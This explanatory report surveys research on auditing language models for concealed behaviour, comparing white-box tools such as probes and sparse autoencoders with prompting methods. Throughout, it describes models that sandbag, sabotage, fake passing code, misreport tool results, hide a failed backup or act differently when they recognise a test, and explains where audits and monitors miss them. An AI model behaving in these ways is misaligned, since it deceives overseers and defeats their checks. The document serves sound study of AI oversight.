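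On ordinary prompts, white-box tools raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. The tools included SAEs and the *logit lens*, which converts an activation from a middle layer into the words the model would write next if it stopped there. To check that the tools were detecting the secret itself, the researchers also applied them to the original models, which had no secret. The output from those models didn't help the auditor, and sometimes misled it, except for a small benefit with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

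When the prompt asked for the secret directly, the most successful technique was instead *prefilling*, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish. Prefilling requires no access to activations. With this technique or a variant in which the model writes the user's lines, the auditor succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the encoded instruction and for the user's gender. White-box tools improved on the conversation alone in both settings but were less successful than prefilling. For the secret word, all the methods were largely ineffective on direct questions. Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker white-box results by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret internally, which leaves little to find in the activations.

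For an earlier draft of the paper, the researchers trained two of the model families almost entirely on conversations related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made white-box tools look unrealistically effective on the secret-word models. For the later version, they added ten times as many unrelated conversations. The correction matters for every experiment of this type, because training data can make tools look too effective even when nothing is wrong with the tools or the scoring.

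### Models that underperform on purpose

Developers often decide on safeguards by testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If a model deliberately does badly on such a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*, it could reach the public with too little protection. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave a blue team five models and asked which were sandbagging. Two were, and the other three were benign, though some had quirks that could arouse suspicion.

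In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, vary the prompts and train probes on the models' activations, but it could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three benign ones, mainly because it relied on transcripts and prompting. The deception probes had correctly indicated that the missed model was sandbagging. Their scores were clearly elevated across many tests, and a later analysis confirmed that the scores were higher when the model was underperforming. The blue team had seen the scores but did not trust them enough to act on them.

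This distrust was reasonable, because the probes also responded to harmless quirks and did not work at all on the second sandbagging model. The team noticed this failure because it had asked the models to underperform and checked whether the scores rose. On one benign model, the scores looked suspicious only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared with a larger and more varied set. The game therefore gives no success rate for probes alone, but it shows that an auditor can get a correct reading from a probe without having good grounds to believe it.

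In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training the sandbagging models on a single correct solution to a test task restored their full performance on that task. The team identified the model it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. Some benign models also improved, by up to 10 percentage points on one science test, which looked like evidence of sandbagging. The second sandbagging model underperformed only on a task for which the team had no time to run this training, and the team judged it benign.

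The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they already knew the answers, and remain divided on whether SAEs would have helped. Some features related to errors and refusals looked suspicious in the sandbagging models. But in the unmodified Llama model, the most active feature during the tests was labeled as relating to refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging.

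### False alarms and clean models

The reward-model game included no clean model, so it could not measure how often auditors accuse a harmless one. A team that always reported a hidden objective would have been right every time that one existed, though it would still have had to identify the objective, which is much harder. Later games added clean models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a person working with an automated agent applied Anthropic's own pre-release audit methods to three models trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones. The saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing.

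| Game | Models with planted behaviour | Identified | Clean models | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reward-model game | 1 | by 3 of 4 teams | 0 | not measurable |
| Taylor and colleagues, trial game with simpler models | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Taylor and colleagues, final game, no training of the models | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, final game, with training | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
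| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

These numbers are too small to estimate how often audits wrongly accuse clean models. An audit that wrongly accused half of all clean models would still clear both models in a game like the last one a quarter of the time. Taylor and colleagues state that ten test models and one blue team allow no statistical guarantee. The contrast between their trial and final games also suggests that the rate depends heavily on how odd the clean models look, and released models have many odd habits.

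Researchers have since built larger collections of test models, which help with the statistics but still consist of planted behaviours.

### From planted behaviours to natural ones

A reader of Anthropic's announcement of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* objected that the teams' success depended on the training data, and that much of this success might disappear if a model acquired a hidden tendency during reinforcement learning instead. One of the researchers largely agreed. He thought it plausibly quite important, for all the techniques, that the model had read documents explicitly describing AI systems with this objective. Those documents may have given the model a ready-made explanation of its own behaviour, which an auditor could then find in its activations or get it to reveal. Given an empty prompt, the model produced revealing texts 2.4 per cent of the time, which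 he regarded as purely a by-product of the training. He expected the rate to be close to zero if the documents were mixed into the model's original training data.

Another reader doubted that the team without training data was as skilled as professional jailbreakers, people who specialise in getting models to break their rules. If it was not, its failure is weaker evidence of the limits of black-box testing. Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and described the game as practice for auditors and a source of ideas.

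Planted behaviours could also be harder to detect than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that their models learned to underperform directly and may have had no clear representation of doing so. If a model decided to underperform, its reasoning or activations might reveal the decision, though it might also be better at resisting investigation. Cywiński and colleagues, however, expect secrets that arise over several stages of training to be spread more widely through the network, and so harder for their methods to find.

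Auditors in a game also know more than auditors of a released model. They know that researchers have prepared the models, and in the reward-model game they eventually received an example of the behaviour. Their task is more like an investigation after an accident than a check before release. In the backup case, someone trying to explain the false report would already know what the model had done, but an auditor before release would not know to look at backups.

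*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that had done well in auditing games also help with behaviours that nobody planted. AI agents predicted whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and the researchers checked each prediction by running the changed prompt. They tested an activation oracle, an NLA and an SAE because each had provided uplift in earlier games. Agents given any of these tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This does not refute the earlier results, because the behaviours were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, and predicting the effect of a prompt change is a different task from finding a concealed aim. But it counts against assuming that a tool that helps in a game will also help outside it.

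### Scientific support without proof in practice

In court, these experiments would carry some weight as evidence of the state of science. Each has a known answer, which was hidden from the investigators in the main games. Cywiński's group added a control with unmodified models, and several groups published their models for others to test. An expert could fairly cite the experiments for the claim that a concealed objective can leave readable traces in a model's activations and that white-box tools sometimes find them. Opposing counsel would probably note that Samuel Marks of Anthropic co-authored all these studies, including the replication. That leaves fewer independent confirmations than the number of papers suggests, though it does not make the findings wrong.

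At the top level, it also matters whether a precaution is necessary. The sandbagging game shows that reading transcripts and varying prompts can miss a concealed tendency, so a developer has reason to go beyond ordinary questioning. But training on a single example helped the team more than any white-box tool did, and prefilling was more successful than SAEs at extracting secrets. On this evidence, an expert would find it hard to argue that the additional check must be an interpretability tool.

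An auditing game alone cannot provide the proof in practice that the state of the art requires, because a model with one narrowly trained flaw is not obviously comparable to a commercial one. The game run by Treutlein and colleagues comes closest because it used a developer's actual audit procedure. It supports the claim that this procedure would catch a Claude model that openly sabotaged Anthropic. But the model in the backup case concealed its failure, and its developer would need evidence from audits of real models to show that an audit could have caught it.

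## Comparative tests of interpretability tools against simpler methods

In the backup case, the company could admit that it never looked inside its model but argue that a probe or an SAE would have told its testers nothing more than they learned by questioning the model at length. To check such a claim, researchers have to compare investigators who have a white-box tool with investigators who use the best black-box methods. Several groups did so in 2026 and found that some white-box tools help in some settings, that well-organised prompting usually helps more, and that SAEs rarely beat simpler methods.

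### A gain that prompting could explain

An interpretability tool can appear to help only because the investigators working without it questioned the model poorly. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the *elicitation confounder*. Suppose investigators find a hidden tendency in 30 per cent of test models by ordinary conversation and in 50 per cent with an SAE. If they could also have reached 50 per cent without the SAE, by starting the model's answer with "I did this because", then the 20-point difference reflects the control group's weak questioning rather than any advantage of the SAE.

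They also derive a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the exchanges an investigator has seen, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on that input. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible prediction of Y, then

Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much information the tool's output adds about the decision beyond D, V and X. If it is zero, the tool cannot improve the best prediction. If it is 0.02 (measured with natural logarithms), the tool can add at most √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points. The formula applies to a perfect predictor, but a real investigator may overlook something in a transcript. A tool can help her by drawing her attention to it, even if the tool adds no new information, but it can also distract her.

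Researchers began to compare SAEs with simpler methods in earnest in early 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on SAE features were worse than ordinary probes at recognising harmful intent in users' prompts, and gave SAE research a lower priority. Around the same time, Kantamneni and colleagues studied *sparse probing*, in which a classifier uses only a few SAE features. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues' summary, the SAEs' apparent advantage shrank once the comparison included a stronger ordinary probe, which learns how much weight to give each word's activation. Another group had reported good results for SAE classifiers, but compared them with a probe that read only the last word's activation. Lamsiyah and colleagues do not attribute the whole disagreement to this choice, because the two studies also differed in other ways.

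SAEs have also done poorly in some steering tests. When researchers tried to make a small Llama model answer in a chosen language, a direction computed straight from the activations scored 84.5, while an SAE-based direction scored 42.3. The two methods worked at different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary probes for known properties and find SAEs more attractive for exploration.

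### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

An auditor looking for unknown tendencies has to explore. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools for this task on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 behaviours each planted in four versions. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. In one that is close to the backup case, the model responds to an impossible programming problem by writing code that only satisfies the given tests and presenting it as a complete solution.

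Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and the other half from 40,000 documents about invented evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. The milder version of this training used answers that another language model had rewritten to remove the confession. The harsher version also trained the models to avoid the original confessions.

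The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the model under test in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and configuration was run 16 times, for a total of nearly 12,000 investigations.

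The default agent, which could only chat, succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its runs. The three best tools were all *scaffolded* black-box tools. In these, a second language model writes many varied prompts, runs them on the model under test and returns all the answers. Scaffolded text completion, where the model continues raw text outside the chat format, raised success to 58.0 per cent. Scaffolded versions of writing the user's lines and of prefilling reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent respectively.

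The average effect of the five white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Success with white-box tools, compared with the default agent |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Conversations | Milder | about 34% in both cases |
| Documents | Harsher | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Harsher | 3.8 points lower |

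Activation oracles and one form of steering were the most useful of the five. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any class of models. Steering the model towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

SAEs clearly helped in one case. A group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. On one of these models, the default agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, the agent noticed features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and succeeded in 8 of 16. But it succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and 15 with scaffolded prefilling, so the SAE wasn't necessary here either.

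The comparison favours the black-box tools in some respects. Without scaffolding, the same three tools reached only about 35 per cent, no better than plain chat, so most of their success came from the second model's work on the prompts. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle had filters or repeated queries to deal with noise, but they read the model's activations on 50 generic prompts rather than on the answers that the agent had found suspicious. Text completion also suits models that learned from documents, which partly explains its 86.6 per cent success on the easiest class. Effort spent on better prompts seems to have improved results more than effort spent on these particular white-box tools. White-box tools might do as well if they had comparable scaffolding.

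### The tool-to-agent gap

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence about the planted behaviour. Several tools that did well on this check did not make the agent more successful, which the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*. In some cases the agent neglected the tool. For example, it never tried unscaffolded text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

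The agents often failed to form the right hypothesis even when they had the relevant evidence. For a model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems, the SAE's output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code but did not check whether the solutions worked. An auditor of the model in the backup case could make the same mistake by noticing a feature for backup reports but never comparing a report with the actual backup.

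A test of a tool's output is therefore weak evidence of the tool's value in an audit. The gap between output quality and audit value might narrow with more capable agents, since Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available. But success is probably easier in AuditBench than it would be in practice, because every model has a planted behaviour, the agent knows this, and it can make ten guesses. Without clean models, the benchmark also can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

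### Pando: models that misstate their own reasons

Zhong and colleagues designed Pando to remove the elicitation confounder by controlling a model's descriptions of itself. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. Each input has ten labelled fields, and each rule depends on one to four of them. In one scenario, the decision is whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might be to violate it if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

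A third of the models learned to state their true rule when asked for a reason. Another third learned to give a false rule based on entirely different fields, and the rest received no training in explanations. The investigator, GPT-5.1, received ten decisions and, in most conditions, one tool's output for the same ten inputs. It proposed a rule, and a second model applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The table shows the percentage of these predictions that were correct, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

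| Information besides the ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason, from prefilling | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a refinement of gradient attribution | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

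When the model's explanation of its behavior is truthful, asking the model works at least as well as any white-box method. When the explanation is false or missing, gradient-based methods add roughly 3 to 5 points. SAEs and circuit tracing do not reliably improve results in any of the three conditions.

The benefit of the gradient methods is clearer in how well the investigator named the right fields. Relevance patching raised a score that penalizes both missed and wrongly named fields from 61.6 to 78.4 for models without trained explanations. The investigator still had trouble finding the exact thresholds, so much of this gain did not carry over to the predictions. The advantage was also greater when the investigator had less information. With three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching added about ten points to accuracy for models whose explanations were missing or false.

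To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues analysed what each tool's scores depended on in a car-buying scenario. More than half of the variation in relevance patching scores depended on whether a field was part of the hidden rule. For the logit lens, 47 per cent depended on which field it was, such as brand or colour, and only about 2 per cent on whether the field was part of the rule. SAE scores separated relevant from irrelevant fields no better than chance. This makes sense because a feature for "red" can be active whenever the car is red, even if colour has no effect on the decision, whereas a gradient reflects how much colour affects the decision.

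Pando's rules are short checklists over labelled fields. A tendency to deceive customers is unlikely to take that form, so the positive result for gradients may not carry over to commercial models. Zhong and colleagues consider the negative results more informative, because a tool that fails on a simple task is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. This is plausible but not certain, since a small model with a narrowly trained rule could be unusually ill-suited to an SAE.

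### CHIVE: behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues built an automated procedure called CHIVE to collect the cases for their negative result on natural behaviours. The prompts come mostly from real conversations. CHIVE samples 30 answers to each prompt and picks out an unexpected behaviour, and an agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused most of the errors.

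A second agent had to predict the outcome of such experiments from the transcript, with or without a tool. Its score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen true prediction above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the transcript alone. With an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE, it scored between 0.808 and 0.812. GPT-5.5 did not benefit from the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the NLA. These agents are much stronger than the one in AuditBench. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on better prompts and settings for each tool, but still found no improvement over the transcript alone.

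The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the detail that the experiment changed and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA texts stated the causal link for only three. The agent had to guess the link from concepts that appeared near each other, and sometimes guessed wrong. In a task about the streaming platform Twitch, for example, the user had not named a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from another tool's default setting. The NLA text at that point was about famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

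Karvonen and colleagues think this explains the contrast with auditing games. A planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually a detail of the prompt, which an agent can also find by reading the transcript.

The result depends on restricting the agents to read-only access, which let them read activations but not change the prompt or steer the model. If they had been allowed to edit the prompt, they could have run the experiment instead of predicting its outcome, and steering would have let them do nearly the same. The restriction was necessary for this test, but it excluded the interventions that provide the best evidence in white-box work. Karvonen and colleagues also did not test gradient attribution, the only white-box method that helped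 in Pando. CHIVE is therefore evidence against reading activations alone, but much weaker evidence against white-box audits that include causal tests.

A developer can investigate most such behaviours by editing prompts, for one or two dollars per case. The negative result matters more for questions that editing prompts cannot settle, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested caused a particular answer. An auditor cannot check the tool's output in such cases, and CHIVE gives little reason to trust it unchecked.

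### The influence of the test model's training

Even within AuditBench, the same tools helped on some models and did harm on others. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examine whether the way researchers make test models, called *model organisms*, could explain this. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour can damage its general abilities. A sample of Pando's models kept 86 per cent of the original Gemma model's score for chat quality, but only 47 per cent of its score for how natural its written reasoning looks.

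Wang and colleagues took 80 of Pando's hidden rules and trained new models with a gentler method, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This avoided much of the damage. The logit lens tended to improve more at revealing the rules of models that regained more general knowledge and chat quality. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain the logit lens's poor result in Pando.

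The researchers' own test models, 163 versions of a small Llama model with a planted bias in medical answers, gave more mixed results. A tool related to the logit lens revealed more of a racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less of a gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality. All three white-box tools helped the investigator find the racial bias, but one of them, honesty steering, made the age bias harder to find. These correlations don't show whether better test models would make white-box tools more or less useful overall. An expert witness who quotes a single figure for a tool's uplift should also say how researchers trained the test models behind it.

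### Whether a reading reflects a cause

A tool's success rate does not establish what its output refers to. This matters if an audit report states that a model "knew" a backup had failed, or that a particular internal state made it lie.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that a probe relies on also drive the model's answers. They applied a published truth probe to Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. Using an SAE, they ranked features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and then by how strongly the model's answer depended on them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

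The researchers then removed groups of features from the activations. Removing features that ranked high on both lists reversed the model's answer in 13 to 27 per cent of cases, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on reversed it in 6 per cent of cases, and removing random features in 1 per cent. Nearly all the reversals they examined went from "true" to "false", whatever the correct answer was, so the intervention changed the model's answers without making it more honest.

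The study covers one probe on one mid-sized model, and the SAE reproduced the activations only approximately. Still, it adds experimental support to the warning that a probe's score does not explain how the model uses the information. A probe can reliably detect deception even if most of the features it relies on have little influence on the answer, but it may fail if those features stop occurring with deception.

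SAE features also call for caution, because results can depend on details that seem unimportant. In one study that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, sentiment circuits in Gemma-2-2B improved a classification score by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another.

The dispute about NLAs concerns evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested. The researchers who introduced NLAs supported their readings by showing that measured awareness changed as expected when they compared tests with ordinary use, steered the model, or made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object, as they do to the odd-number experiment, that other states would pass the same checks, such as one that responds to artificial wording or the format of a benchmark.

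They also worry about how people outside the field will use NLA texts. Anthropic announced the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", and a regulator who takes this literally may treat an NLA text as testimony, or may clear a model because no suspicious text appeared. The second mistake seems more dangerous for an audit, because each of Anthropic's NLAs reads a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and cannot show what the model encodes elsewhere.

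### Small models, public tools and the search for hypotheses

Developers who use white-box audits can raise serious objections to these results. The test models are much smaller than commercial ones, and the SAEs were public releases that may be worse than those a company can train for its own model. Interpretability tools may also help auditors most early on, when they need ideas about what to look for, and scores for correct predictions may not reflect that benefit.

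The point about size has some merit, because the models in these comparisons have between 2 and 70 billion weights and none is a frontier model. SAEs provided no consistent benefit at either end of this range, so there is no sign yet that greater size solves their problems. But the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims about a text than those for a small open model, so the failure of NLAs in CHIVE may understate what an in-house version can do.

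AuditBench, Pando and CHIVE all relied on public SAEs. The most relevant test of an in-house SAE, Anthropic's reward-model game, gives developers little support, because a plain semantic search found the decisive documents equally well. A better SAE would have cleaner features and miss fewer concepts. According to Pando's analysis, however, a feature's activity mainly shows what the text mentions, so auditors would also need attribution or interventions to find out what affects the decision. Outsiders cannot test a company's private tools, so a company that claims they are better should publish its own comparison with black-box methods.

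Karvonen and colleagues tested the argument about hypotheses on four published cases in which an NLA had pointed to the cause of odd behaviour in a Claude model. In one, the model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included translated prompts with untranslated answers. The researchers described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models whose training had ended before the NLA paper appeared, and asked for five hypotheses. In all four cases, each model named the right cause within its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The sample is small, and whoever wrote the descriptions already knew the causes. But the result suggests that an auditor who has already noticed a strange behaviour can get similar hypotheses by asking a capable language model.

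AuditBench also tests how well tools help auditors form hypotheses, since its agents had to identify a behaviour without being told anything about it. Activation oracles gave the agents useful ideas on some models, which supports the developers' argument, but scaffolded prompting gave them better ones. Neither study tested large-scale screening, in which auditors run a tool over thousands of transcripts and follow up any strange readings. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this as a real use, and it might be the most valuable one for a developer before release, because nobody has yet noticed a behaviour to explain.

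The evidence against SAEs is fairly strong for such a young field. Anthropic researchers co-authored both AuditBench and CHIVE, and had no obvious interest in poor results for tools that their company develops. Zhong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a similar conclusion with a different design. The customer's expert in the backup case would therefore have a stronger argument if she criticised the company for not using scaffolded prompting, the most successful method in the largest comparison, than for not using an SAE. She could cite Pando in favour of gradient attribution, but only for small models with simple rules. The company could not claim that thorough questioning would have been enough. On the AuditBench models with the harsher training and behaviours learned from conversations, no tool of either kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and the agents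 failed in nearly four out of five runs.

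## What system cards report from audits of released models

None of the models in these comparisons was a commercial product. Much of the published evidence about models that customers use is in system cards, which have roughly the standing of case reports in medicine. A case report on one unusual patient can show that a condition occurs and suggest how it develops, but not how common it is or whether another doctor would have made the same diagnosis. System cards have the same limits, and their findings can't be checked against a known answer. The developer also writes the system card, and chooses which investigations to run and which examples to publish.

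Anthropic has reported on its models' internals in system cards since September 2025, so readers can follow how one company's methods and claims have changed. The cards include much that reflects poorly on the company, which suggests that it did not select the findings purely for advertising. But outsiders cannot repeat the analyses, because Anthropic keeps the models' weights and the tools it trains on them private. Many of the analyses also examine a *snapshot*, a copy saved during training, that differs from the version customers received.

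### Suppressing a model's recognition of a test

The first in the series, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, mainly examines evaluation awareness. During training, the model increasingly remarked that a scenario looked like a test. Models rarely act harmfully after such remarks, so good test results might not carry over to real use. Testers can exclude answers that mention a test, but this only helps if the model always mentions its suspicion.

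The researchers looked for unspoken recognition by training an SAE on the middle layer and comparing an early snapshot with the final model. In two of four sets of alignment tests, the feature whose activity grew most was one they labelled "fake or suspicious content". For one of these sets, they measured the feature's activity only on the prompts, so it could not have been responding to the model's own remarks. The same rankings include features for word fragments, explicit role-play and the colons in data files, and a person had to decide which entries counted as findings.

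A second method, logit diff amplification, needs only the scores that two versions of a model give to each possible next word:

amplified score = s_new + α(s_new − s_old)

If α is 1, a word that scores 2.0 in the new version and 1.5 in the old one gets an amplified score of 2.5. The amplification exaggerates whatever training has changed. The amplified Sonnet 4.5 described scenarios as tests more often than the unamplified model did, and often earlier in its answers.

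Neither result shows that the recognition affected the model's conduct. To test this, the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions. Ten were SAE features, and four were differences between prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. They used 100 *honeypots*, invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 called the situation a test in more than 80 per cent of cases and never acted harmfully. Suppressing any of the directions made it mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them also led to harmful actions, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of cases. Suppressing ten random SAE features instead led to no harmful actions.

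This is the clearest causal result in the series, although the effect is small. The 8 per cent rate represents eight answers from 100 prompts and is the highest among 14 directions. The researchers had also tuned the steering for the largest effect that left the text coherent. The results for random features show that not just any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. The chosen directions might still encode good conduct as well as the recognition of a test, which Anthropic considers less likely but cannot exclude. In one case the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the deletion, which could also mean that steering had damaged its reasoning.

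The effect varied with the test. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, suppression raised the number of harmful actions from zero to one or a few, while on a test about financial crimes the number stayed at zero. In longer simulated conversations, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue aims of its own. In one, it kept a mine running while the waste poisoned villages downstream. The unsteered model had recognised this scenario as a test and declined to take part. Even with steering, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than its predecessor Sonnet 4, which took harmful actions in about 11 per cent of the honeypots and more than 40 per cent of the sabotage prompts. Anthropic therefore attributes the improvement partly to the recognition of tests and partly to better conduct.

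The researchers also checked whether the features mattered without steering. They sampled 1,000 answers from an earlier snapshot and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the features' activity predicted which answers were harmful slightly better than chance. This supports the steering result, but Anthropic says the features explain little of the variation. For a developer, a perfect score on such honeypots is weaker evidence than it looks, and reading the answers alone would not have shown how much weaker.

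Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, only one of four directions clearly increased misconduct in automated audits, in which another model generates scenarios and converses with the model under test. That direction was the difference between undergoing a test and having a conversation, and the increase was mostly in help with misuse. The researchers used directions from unrelated pairs of sentences as controls, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Anthropic also offers a harmless explanation of the result. Checking whether a request is a test may be one way the model detects misuse, in which case this would also protect it in real use.

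Misconduct stayed near zero under all the steering conditions on tests that tempt the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. But the steering had not removed the model's recognition that it was being tested. When the researchers read the activations at 50 random positions in each blackmail answer, they still fairly often found signs of this recognition that the model had not put into words. The experiment therefore does not show how the model would act if it believed the scenario was real.

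Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners, reports a further version of the experiment. Suppressing three new directions in an early snapshot moderately increased misconduct, again mostly help with misuse, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The steered model still behaved better than Opus 4.6 did without steering. The directions and scenarios differ from card to card, so the results cannot be combined into a trend. But suppression did some harm in all three cards, which is a form of repetition, although the same company ran all three experiments.

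### Recognition that the model does not mention

Steering shows what changes when a model's recognition of a test is weaker, but not how often the model recognises a test without saying so. To measure that, Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in words. The Opus 4.6 card calls it an "activation oracle", although it writes free descriptions and does not accept questions as input. The Mythos Preview card uses the newer name "activation verbalizer", which is the half of an NLA that produces text.

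Anthropic applied the verbalizer to Mythos Preview at the start of each of the model's turns, and an automated grader looked for signs that the model suspected a test. The researchers had first removed scenarios that openly mentioned an evaluation. They found no sign of recognition in 83.0 per cent of the turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4 per cent and clear signs in 7.6 per cent. In most of the clear cases, the model had said nothing about a test. The share with no unspoken recognition was lower when counted by conversation, at 71.3 per cent.

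As a control, the researchers took the same measurement on 465 internal sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3 per cent) showed unspoken recognition. This is the closest published figure to a false-alarm rate for the verbalizer, but it covers only ordinary programming. Anthropic warns that the rate could be higher in real situations where more is at stake. In one audit scenario, a simulated bank customer hinted at suicide, and the verbalizer's text described the exchange as a safety test. The control does not show what the verbalizer would write about a real customer who hinted at suicide.

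The researchers also used a second method, a direction computed from prompts with and without an explicit mention of a test. It was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Both methods flagged the four examples in the card, so these look more certain than a typical case. In one, the model refused to help buy weapons-grade uranium, citing the dangers of proliferation, while the verbalizer's text referred to a safety evaluation.

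Anthropic noticed no obvious difference in alignment scores between scenarios with frequent unspoken recognition of a test and the others. The measurement therefore supports only the claim that the model sometimes represents a scenario as a test without mentioning it. Evidence for the claim that this changes the model's behavior comes from the steering experiments, which used a different snapshot of the model and slightly different scenarios.

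A smaller finding in the Opus 4.6 card concerns a published experiment in which a fictional company, Jones Foods, wanted a model to play down animal welfare. Given a prompt in the same format, an early snapshot occasionally referred to the company's instructions, although they were not in the prompt. The final model no longer did this when Anthropic repeated the prompt, but the tool's descriptions of the model's activations still mentioned Jones Foods, and often December 2024, the month the experiment was published. Anyone reading only the answer would have thought the association was gone. However, the tool is a further-trained copy of the model and may well have been trained on text about the same experiment, so it could have supplied some of the details, and Anthropic reports no causal check.

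### Explaining behaviour that testers had already seen

White-box tools can also help testers find the cause of a strange behaviour. One example in the Opus 4.6 card involves a rigged calculator. Automated audits had shown that the model sometimes misreported a tool's result if the result was wrong or surprising. In the case Anthropic examined, the calculator returned 492, but the model claimed that the calculator had returned the correct answer, 491. SAE features for deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model meant to deceive.

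An attribution graph suggested a different cause. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its answer, one pathway carried "ends in 92" from the tool's result and a stronger one carried "ends in 91" from its own earlier calculation. Deception features were active after the model had written the number. The researchers also had the model write the user's next message, and it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?". These findings were consistent with the conclusion from the NLA text that the model had not planned to deceive.

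Anthropic reports no experiment in which it blocked one of the two pathways, so the explanation remains a plausible hypothesis. Still, the case shows how a hasty reading of SAE features could lead to a serious accusation. If an expert in the backup case found a deception feature active just after the word "completed", she would still need evidence from just before the word to show that the model wrote it to mislead the customer.

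The same card describes early versions of Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in other languages. In five such transcripts, the tool's descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model began writing in it. In the Russian case, an SAE feature for Russia also became active early in the prompt, before any direct clue to the user's language. The researchers could therefore tell when the model had made its assumption about the user's language. Explaining why it did so would require examining the training data, and they report no intervention on the feature.

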